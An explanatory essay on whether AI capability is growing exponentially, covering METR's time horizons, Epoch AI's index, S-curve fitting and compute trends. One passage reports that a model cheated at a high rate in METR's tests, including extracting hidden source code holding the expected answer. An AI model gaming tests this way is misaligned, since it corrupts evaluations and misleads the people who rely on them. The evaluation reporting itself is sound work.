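Exponential growth bias pushes estimates down, so it could contribute to the low forecasts of FRI's panels but cannot explain the high ones in *AI 2027*. A low forecast does not by itself show that the forecaster is biased. In the Swiss experiment, participants were given the growth rate and the period, so an answer of 15,000 was wrong. AI forecasters disagree about whether the growth rate will hold. An expert may know that time horizons have doubled every seven months but doubt that this will continue, because chips or money may run short. That expert may be wrong about chips or money, but is not underestimating how quickly compound growth adds up.

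The bias more plausibly explains how people react to AI when they don't calculate anything. Lammers, Crusius and Gast's participants remembered five days of growth as closer to linear than it was, even though they had just followed it in the news. A manager or politician who relies on memory of how AI has improved since last year has no better record to work from, and is likely to make the same mistake.

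Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each expert for today's level and the doubling time they expect, and then for a forecast. Suppose three experts agree that a time horizon is now one hour, and each forecasts it two years ahead. The first expects it to double every six months and answers 16 hours, which is consistent. The second also expects it to double every six months but answers 5 hours, showing exponential growth bias by adding one hour every six months instead of doubling. The third expects it to double only once a year and answers 4 hours, which is the lowest forecast but shows no bias because it matches the expected doubling time.

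## Is AI capability really growing exponentially?

The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise faster in 2024, but it has risen linearly since then. The two findings are compatible because task length is measured in hours and the index in points, and neither is a unit of capability itself.

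### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because 2 is the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

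The original set had 170 tasks, according to Ge and colleagues. They included 66 short steps of ordinary programming work and machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. For the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones.

METR then connects an AI model to software tools and has it attempt every task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its computing allowance. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis instead of time:

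p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

When METR first measured GPT-5, in August 2025, it put the model's time horizon at 137 minutes and found an 80% success rate at about 25 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds at about 95% of four-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean it has an even chance on every task.

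In the last step, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons:

log h = c + k · d

where d is the release date. The doubling time is ln 2 / k if the logarithm is natural. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for this line. An R² that high proves little over one or two doublings, but the original record ran from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour in early 2025, which is nearly 11. Over that range METR found that the exponential fitted much better than a straight line through the hours themselves.

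### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's series since GPT-4, using the rounded values in Timothy Lee's account for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.2.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
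| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled seven and a half times in 35 months, or about every 140 days. METR has published doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days, each measured over a shorter period than the last. These correspond to the time horizon growing by a factor of 3.4, 6.9 and 17 a year.

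A shorter period contains fewer record-setting models, so one or two of them can have more effect on the trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together was 89 days. New models had come out, but METR had also changed its tasks. METR noted that the new estimates for individual models generally fell within the old confidence intervals, so revisions that were small compared with the uncertainty helped to change the apparent rate of progress considerably.

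By November 2026, four months had become a commonly cited doubling time, and it is a reasonable reading of the recent data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes that figure to METR's original chart, but the original finding was seven months.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for people who failed a task and for tasks that few people attempted. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.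 If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The slope would change if, for example, METR had assigned its fastest people to the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

METR's March 2026 correction slightly reduced the slope, because it lowered the estimates for recent models the most. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. METR had first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, and the correction reduced it to 12. That 17% cut removes about a quarter of a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time since GPT-4 by roughly 4%.

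### A higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon

A user who needs an AI system to succeed four times out of five has to give it much shorter tasks. Setting p to 80% in METR's formula gives

h80 = h · 4^(−1/β)

GPT-5's 80% time horizon in August 2025 was about a fifth of its 50% time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% time horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes and the 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% raises the odds of success from 4 to 1 to 99 to 1, and GPT-5's calculated time horizon falls to about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

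METR expects time horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, since the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. This requires β to stay about the same, but figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest it may not on real work. They show coding agents' success rates on tasks from OpenAI's own research. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

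METR's curve, drawn through the middle of those two ranges, gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks. The 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because β fell from 1.0 to 0.66. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The evidence for this is weak, because each month has only two success rates and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.

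*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses more of the same data. After allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, it also puts OpenAI's 80% time horizon at 16 minutes, and it puts Google's at about nine minutes using similar data. Extrapolations of METR's chart imply values 33 and 41 times as long. The essay concludes that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than the charts suggest. OpenAI's figures support that conclusion for the 80% time horizon but not for the 50% one. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved, a problem that METR avoids by using fixed tasks.

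### Where METR's scale runs out

METR can locate the point of 50% success only if it has tasks that a model usually fails, and by the spring of 2026 it had too few. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart can therefore show that the latest models are above where the line used to end, but not how far above.

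Cheating made the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs with cheating. In September, METR (2026) reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 using five separate tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

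Critics had objected to the tasks before they became too easy for the models. In Transformer, Nathan Witkin argued that the tasks are too artificial to support any conclusion about jobs. His *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no other people or AI systems take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. These differences limit the kinds of work the trend covers, but they don't make the trend wrong, since the tasks were equally artificial for the weaker models of 2023.

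METR has since tried to extend the chart in both respects. According to Newsroom America, METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the evidence for exponential growth is strongest where a computer can check the answer.

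### Why test scores flatten

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI systems can approach the maximum score on a benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 98%. (Epoch AI had corrected the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.) The score had doubled more than four times in 14 months. It cannot double again because the maximum is 100%, so it will stay nearly flat whether or not AI systems keep improving at mathematics.

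A score's rate of change becomes a poor guide to progress long before the score reaches its maximum. Suppose the underlying skill rose steadily over those 14 months and the score followed a logistic curve. The score would have been 23% a quarter of the way through, 62% at the halfway point, 90% at three quarters and 98% at the end. Judging by the score, progress would have seemed to speed up and then slow down, even though the skill rose at a constant rate.

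### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index works around this ceiling by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare people who sat different exams. Its name is item response theory, and for each AI model and benchmark Epoch AI assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When a is 1, it needs another 2.2 units of capability to reach 90%, and 2.2 more to reach just under 99%.

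A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap. For example, if a newer model took an easy test that an old model also took, and a hard test that the latest model also took, the old and latest models can be placed on one scale. Once a test is too easy for the best models, harder tests determine their scores on the index, so the index has no fixed maximum.

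Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, 16 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI released 13 months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 14 since September 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

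One company's models can improve faster than the industry's best score. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its competitors, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the industry's best score does.

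### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on hidden data, using four measures of progress. The first two were its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. In the table, y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation. The last column shows what each curve means for time horizons, where a straight line in the logarithm is ordinary exponential growth.

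| Curve | Formula | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | One doubling time throughout |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One doubling time for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | Linear pieces | The doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doublings get faster, but ever more gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The growth rate rises by an equal amount each year |
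| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p | The growth rate rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The growth rate rises towards exponential growth of its own |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | The time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date |

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024.

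Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, with at least four or five points, and compared the curve's predictions with all the later data. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process until no data remained. The main criterion was the average size of the errors over the six months after each cut-off. To find near-ties, Epoch AI left out one observation or a block of days at a time and counted how often this changed which curve performed best.

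The reasoning split did best overall on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure, with several accelerating curves close behind. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which used only the main numbered releases of three companies.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and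 can train models on such problems automatically because a computer can check the answers.

The study is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields around the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about what comes next. Epoch AI didn't include an S-curve, and it restricted the last five curves in the table so that they could not slow down. The main test also covered forecasts only six months ahead, and many different curves give similar forecasts over that period.

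### Two measures, one curve

A more basic objection is that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which equal steps represent equal increases, so we can't say whether it grows exponentially or in a straight line. On this view, the index and the time horizon show nearly the same progress, and "exponential" describes the units on the vertical axis.

The formulas support much of this objection. METR's logistic curve can also be written as

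p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is Epoch AI's formula with ln h in place of capability C, ln t in place of difficulty and β in place of a. METR estimates ln h for each model and converts it into hours before publishing it, while Epoch AI publishes its estimate of C without such a conversion. If C and ln h both rise linearly over time, Epoch AI's index will grow linearly and METR's time horizon will grow exponentially.

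According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models that METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the index implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This is close to the four months that people read directly from METR's chart, so the straight line in the index and the exponential in the time horizon are approximately the same trend.

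The agreement between the two measures is limited confirmation, because both rely heavily on programming tasks with checkable answers and could share a distortion. Many of the newer benchmarks in the index test multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are particularly good. If these benchmarks also separate models more sharply than older ones did, the index could steepen without any change in the pace of progress. METR's task set combines very short tasks with long ones, which could cause a similar bend in its trend. WeirdML V2, which is a single benchmark rather than a changing mixture, shows no acceleration, and this fits the explanation here as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

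METR's scale does have one advantage, which is that it measures difficulty separately from AI performance. It uses the time people take to do each task, whereas Epoch AI infers difficulty from the AI scores themselves. If tasks that take people longer had been no harder for AI systems, there would have been no time horizon to plot. The growth in hours is therefore a real finding about these tasks, and hours matter to anyone who pays for work by the hour.

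Hours are still a doubtful unit of capability. GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about 6 hours, and two months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, those two months would have added as much as all previous AI progress. More plausibly, each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, so a steady gain in skill would appear as exponential growth in hours. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR has estimated that specialists may finish some of its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed.

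"Twice as capable" therefore has no clear meaning. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, a ratio of 1.15. At five points per doubling, the same gap is a factor of 16 in task length. The ratio of scores also depends on where Epoch AI set the zero, and would be infinite if the zero were at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Differences in score are less arbitrary than ratios, but they depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. Another rising curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

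Rescaling the axis doesn't change the order of the models as long as higher scores stay higher, but changing the mix of tests can. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index, but when Jaeho Lee separated the benchmarks by subject, it led in mathematics with 170 and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

The choice of axis also doesn't affect when AI reaches a practical threshold. Suppose a company will hand over a certain kind of eight-hour task once an AI system succeeds at 80% of a trial batch. The system will reach that threshold on the same date whether an analyst plots progress in hours, index points or logarithms.

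## Can an exponential be told from an S-curve before it bends?

An S-curve usually can't be told from an exponential before it bends using the data alone. At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is growing only 10% more slowly than a pure exponential, and its inflection point is still about 3.2 initial doubling times away. If the quantity doubled every seven months at first, it now doubles every 7.8 months, and the inflection point is about 22 months away.

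The level of the curve is no better as a warning. Even at the inflection point, an S-curve is only 50% below the exponential it has been following, and a single measurement as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5 could not reveal a gap of that size. Combining many measurements narrows the uncertainty, but METR's published doubling times still range from 89 to 207 days. That range is much wider than the early slowdown in an S-curve, since a doubling time that started at 207 days would have lengthened only to 230 by the time the curve reached 10% of its ceiling.

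### Growth shows early, the ceiling shows late

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty to the equation behind every S-curve:

dy/dt = r · H(y) · y

Here r is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic function, H is 1 − y/K. Forecasters can estimate r well from early measurements, because H is still close to 1. They can't estimate the ceiling well until H has begun to fall, and even then they have to know the shape of H.

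Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point the curve is a perfect exponential, so even unlimited error-free measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

S-curves fitted to noisy data tend to underestimate the ceiling, putting it at about twice today's level and the inflection point close to the present. A ceiling far above the data hardly changes the fit, so only a nearby one lets the curve follow a chance dip in the latest measurements. One S-curve forecast from July 2020 put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by the following year the count was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound.

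Knowing something about the process, such as its growth rate, makes it easier to estimate the ceiling from early data. In a simulation, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. The test favoured accurate estimates, because they had assumed a ceiling between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier ran a similar simulation without averaging over repeats, and the fit found the correct curve only once the data began to level off.

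### How early an ideal observer could detect acceleration

Growth can also become faster than exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves how soon an observer could notice this in a simple model of AI systems that do AI research. In the model, each new idea improves the software by a fixed percentage and makes the next idea arrive sooner. Progress then becomes infinite on a finite date, which Li and colleagues call the explosion.

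Their observer has every advantage. The observer sees each idea arrive, knows the initial rate, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up research if progress were accelerating. After a set number of ideas, the observer decides once between steady and accelerating growth. To keep the risk of error at 5% either way, the number of ideas needed is approximately

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. After n ideas the logarithm has drifted by nℓ, and the evidence, which adds up the squares of these drifts, grows as ℓ²n³. An acceleration one eighth as strong therefore takes four times as many ideas to detect.

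Li and colleagues illustrate this with software that initially doubles in quality about every four and a half months:

| Improvement per idea | Ideas needed | Average time to decision (months) | Average time left before the explosion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small ideas, but almost too late to use the answer if it comes in a few large steps. These cases illustrate a theorem and are not forecasts. Real observers are in a worse position, because they see a handful of model releases a year and don't know ℓ. Without a minimum value for ℓ, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect acceleration, since a sufficiently weak acceleration looks like none.

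The theorem does not cover S-curves, and Li and colleagues leave growth towards a ceiling as an open problem. Such a ceiling is probably harder to detect early, because in their model each idea changes the rate by the same percentage from the beginning, whereas a logistic curve's growth rate falls by only about 1% while the quantity doubles from 1% to 2% of its ceiling.

### An inflection point in June 2025

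The most prominent attempt to find a bend in AI progress is a February 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

The two results differ largely because the teams measured error differently. METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a forecast that is too low by half counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, so a five-minute error counts the same for every model, although it is 3% of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's time horizon and about 150 times GPT-2's.

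To reconstruct the curve, suppose it is a logistic with its inflection point on 6 June 2025, and that it passes through the time horizons of the first and last record-setting models of that period, 56 minutes in February 2025 and 173 minutes in November. Its ceiling is then about three and a half hours. Its value for March 2023 is about four seconds, while GPT-4's actual time horizon was about four minutes. The curve is too low there by a factor of more than 50, but this barely affects the score because the error in raw minutes is only about four.

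Logarithms suit these data better because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the time horizon. For example, GPT-5's confidence interval runs from about half its estimate to a little over twice its estimate. Squared error in minutes gives the most weight to the newest and longest time horizons, which METR knows least precisely in minutes.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

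h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

The time horizon h is the product of a base model's ability b and a boost from reasoning r, which is zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the size of each contribution. The paper multiplies the components because reasoning training works only on a strong base model. With both components as S-curves, the inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper then compares five curves by their mean squared error, the square root of which gives a typical error in minutes.

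| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The table supports S-curves less strongly than it appears to, because only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise the error shown. METR's exponential minimises error in logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-component models to the success rates on individual tasks. The model in the last row, which has two exponential components, has eight times the error of METR's exponential. But with the reasoning boost near zero it reduces to a single exponential, so it could have scored about as well as METR's if they had fitted it for the same purpose. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.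 They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable constants.

Ge and colleagues concluded less than their paper's reputation suggests. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they called continued exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint". They gave the version at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but still disclaimed any rigorous forecast in its abstract.

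The shape of METR's curve also depends on how statisticians convert test results into hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On their scale, a steady gain in ability would make the time horizon grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly afterwards, which a forecaster could mistake for an S-curve. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship, which smooths out this spurt. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially overall.

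### What the next models showed

Claude Opus 4.6 came out within days of Ge and colleagues' paper, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours. Both are far above the reconstructed ceiling of three and a half hours. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by just over half, but a ceiling raised in proportion would still be below six hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, so that result alone might not have ruled out a plateau that had begun by mid-2025, but the two results together do.

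The two-component model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's older exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. Extending METR's 207-day doubling time from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of six to seven hours for February 2026, so the two-component curve was probably too low as well, though still within the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6. A later inflection point for reasoning would correct the fit without changing the model's basic idea.

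METR's original chart cannot show whether the predicted slowdown arrived. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ended with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, a month before the predicted inflection point, and its values above 16 hours are unreliable. Other evidence counts against an immediate plateau. GPT-6 Astra's score in September kept the Epoch Capabilities Index on its earlier trend, and METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, but a few months of data are too little to rule out a gradual slowdown.

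### Bends that forecasters called too early

The essayist Scott Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that every exponential eventually flattens, but he objected that people use this truism to dismiss any worrying forecast, as though the flattening had to begin when they drew their chart. He put Ge and colleagues at the top of a mock hall of fame for this mistake, followed by forecasters of solar power and birth rates.

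In the solar case, successive forecasts showed the amount of new solar power levelling off or even falling, while the actual amount kept growing. The forecasts come from the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*, though Alexander, who relied on a chart by A.E. Hoekstra, attributed them to a "World Energy Organization". The agency builds its scenarios on assumptions about government policy, so part of the error may have come from those assumptions rather than from a mistaken view of the technology. Even so, repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters should have given more weight to the trend.

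In Alexander's birth-rate example, the United Nations repeatedly projected that steady declines in some countries would soon slow, but they continued. He notes that the rate may finally have levelled off in South Korea but was still falling in Colombia and Chile. Sandberg and colleagues add the example of oil production, which the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 would peak worldwide between 1985 and 2000. Others have announced an imminent peak ever since, but output has kept rising.

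These cases show that people sometimes call a bend too early, but not how often. Alexander and Sandberg and colleagues chose them as failures, and nobody has counted the bends that forecasters called correctly or too late. Moore called one too late in 1975, when he predicted a slowdown that came five years earlier than he expected.

Alexander himself gives the air-speed record as an example of a trend that flattened. It rose through three or four generations of engines, starting with propellers, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. Neither would have reached these conclusions by fitting a curve to past records. Sandberg and colleagues also recommend understanding the process behind a trend as the main remedy for unreliable S-curve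 forecasts.

### The age of a trend as a guide

For people who do not claim to understand the process, Alexander proposes a default known as Lindy's law, under which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life already over, f, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend of age a has a total life of a/f, so it lasts at least t more years whenever f is no more than a/(a + t). The probability of that is

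P = a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. It had a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting at least two more years. Its median remaining life was seven years, which would multiply time horizons by about 4,000 at one doubling every seven months.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began in September 2024, when reasoning models appeared and progress sped up, it was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives a 55% chance that it would end within two years. His wording supports this later date. He says the wait for a change of shape should be about as long as the time since the last one, and the acceleration was a change of shape.

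The two figures are compatible if the 22% is the chance that exponential growth ends altogether and the 55% is the chance that its recent faster pace ends, perhaps by returning to the old seven-month doubling. The formula also doesn't distinguish a slowdown from a further acceleration, since both would end the current trend.

Moore's law provides a small test of the rule. In 1965 the yearly doubling had lasted six years, so the rule would have given it a 38% chance of lasting ten more, and it did. In 1975, when it had lasted 16 years, the rule would have given it a 6% chance of ending within a year, and it ended. Two cases cannot validate a probability, but the second shows that the rule ignores evidence other than the trend's age. Moore already knew that the gains from clever design were running out.

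The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful for AI, because people began to study these trends closely when growth became dramatic. Sandberg and colleagues cautiously accept this reasoning for dates, but not for levels. An S-curve is near its bottom or its ceiling most of the time, so an observer has no reason to expect it to be halfway up. The age rule is a useful check on certainty that a trend will end this year, but it is too sensitive to the starting date to serve as a forecast.

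### How S-curves add up to an exponential

A trend can stay exponential even though every technology behind it levels off, as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues modeled what happens when they stop arriving by multiplying together a fixed number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They proved that the product grows exponentially at first, while all the curves are growing, and that its percentage growth rate falls by about one curve's share each time a curve levels off. After the last inflection point, the product plateaus.

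The growth rate stays constant only if a new component replaces each one that levels off. Suppose a new technology reaches the midpoint of its development every 21 months, and each one eventually multiplies capability by eight. Eight is three doublings, so capability doubles every seven months on average. If each technology's contribution follows a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale and takes about 26 months to go from 10% to 90% complete, the doubling time varies only between 6.5 and 7.6 months. That variation would be too small to see on METR's chart.

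Suppose that one of these technologies has no successor. At its midpoint, capability is doubling every 7.2 months, which is within the normal range, and a forecaster would see a long, regular exponential record with no sign of a slowdown. Ten and a half months later, the doubling time is 15 months, and after another ten and a half months it is more than five years.

Earlier technologies arrived in time to replace those that were levelling off, but this doesn't establish that the next one will. Kurzweil extrapolates from these past successions when he claims that a new method always takes over. Ge and colleagues get a plateau by assuming that no new method will, since they include only base models and reasoning in their model. They acknowledge this, and leave it to specialists to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

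## What could keep AI progress going, and what could slow it?

AI progress has been steady because developers have multiplied the resources behind it year after year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain of 15 points takes roughly ten times the resources, whatever the starting level. If resources grow more slowly, progress will slow but not stop. It could speed up if AI systems take over enough of the research that improves them.

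### A worked example

Researchers often combine the resources into one quantity, effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that gets the same result with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 11-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

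Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index responds to computing power. Their estimate works out at about 15 points for every tenfold increase, and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. As a formula,

I = I0 + 15 · log10(R/R0)

where I is the index, R is effective compute, and I0 and R0 are today's values. The table applies this formula to four possible futures, counting five index points as one doubling of the time horizon.

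| From now on | Yearly growth in effective compute | Index points a year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors keep growing | 11-fold | 16 | 4 months |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | 10 | 6 months |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms slow in proportion | 2.1-fold | 5 | 12 months |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5-fold | 2.6 | 23 months |

If all three factors keep growing, the formula gives 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. In every case the index keeps rising in a straight line and the time horizon keeps growing exponentially, but someone used to 16 points a year could easily mistake a rise of 5 points a year for a plateau.

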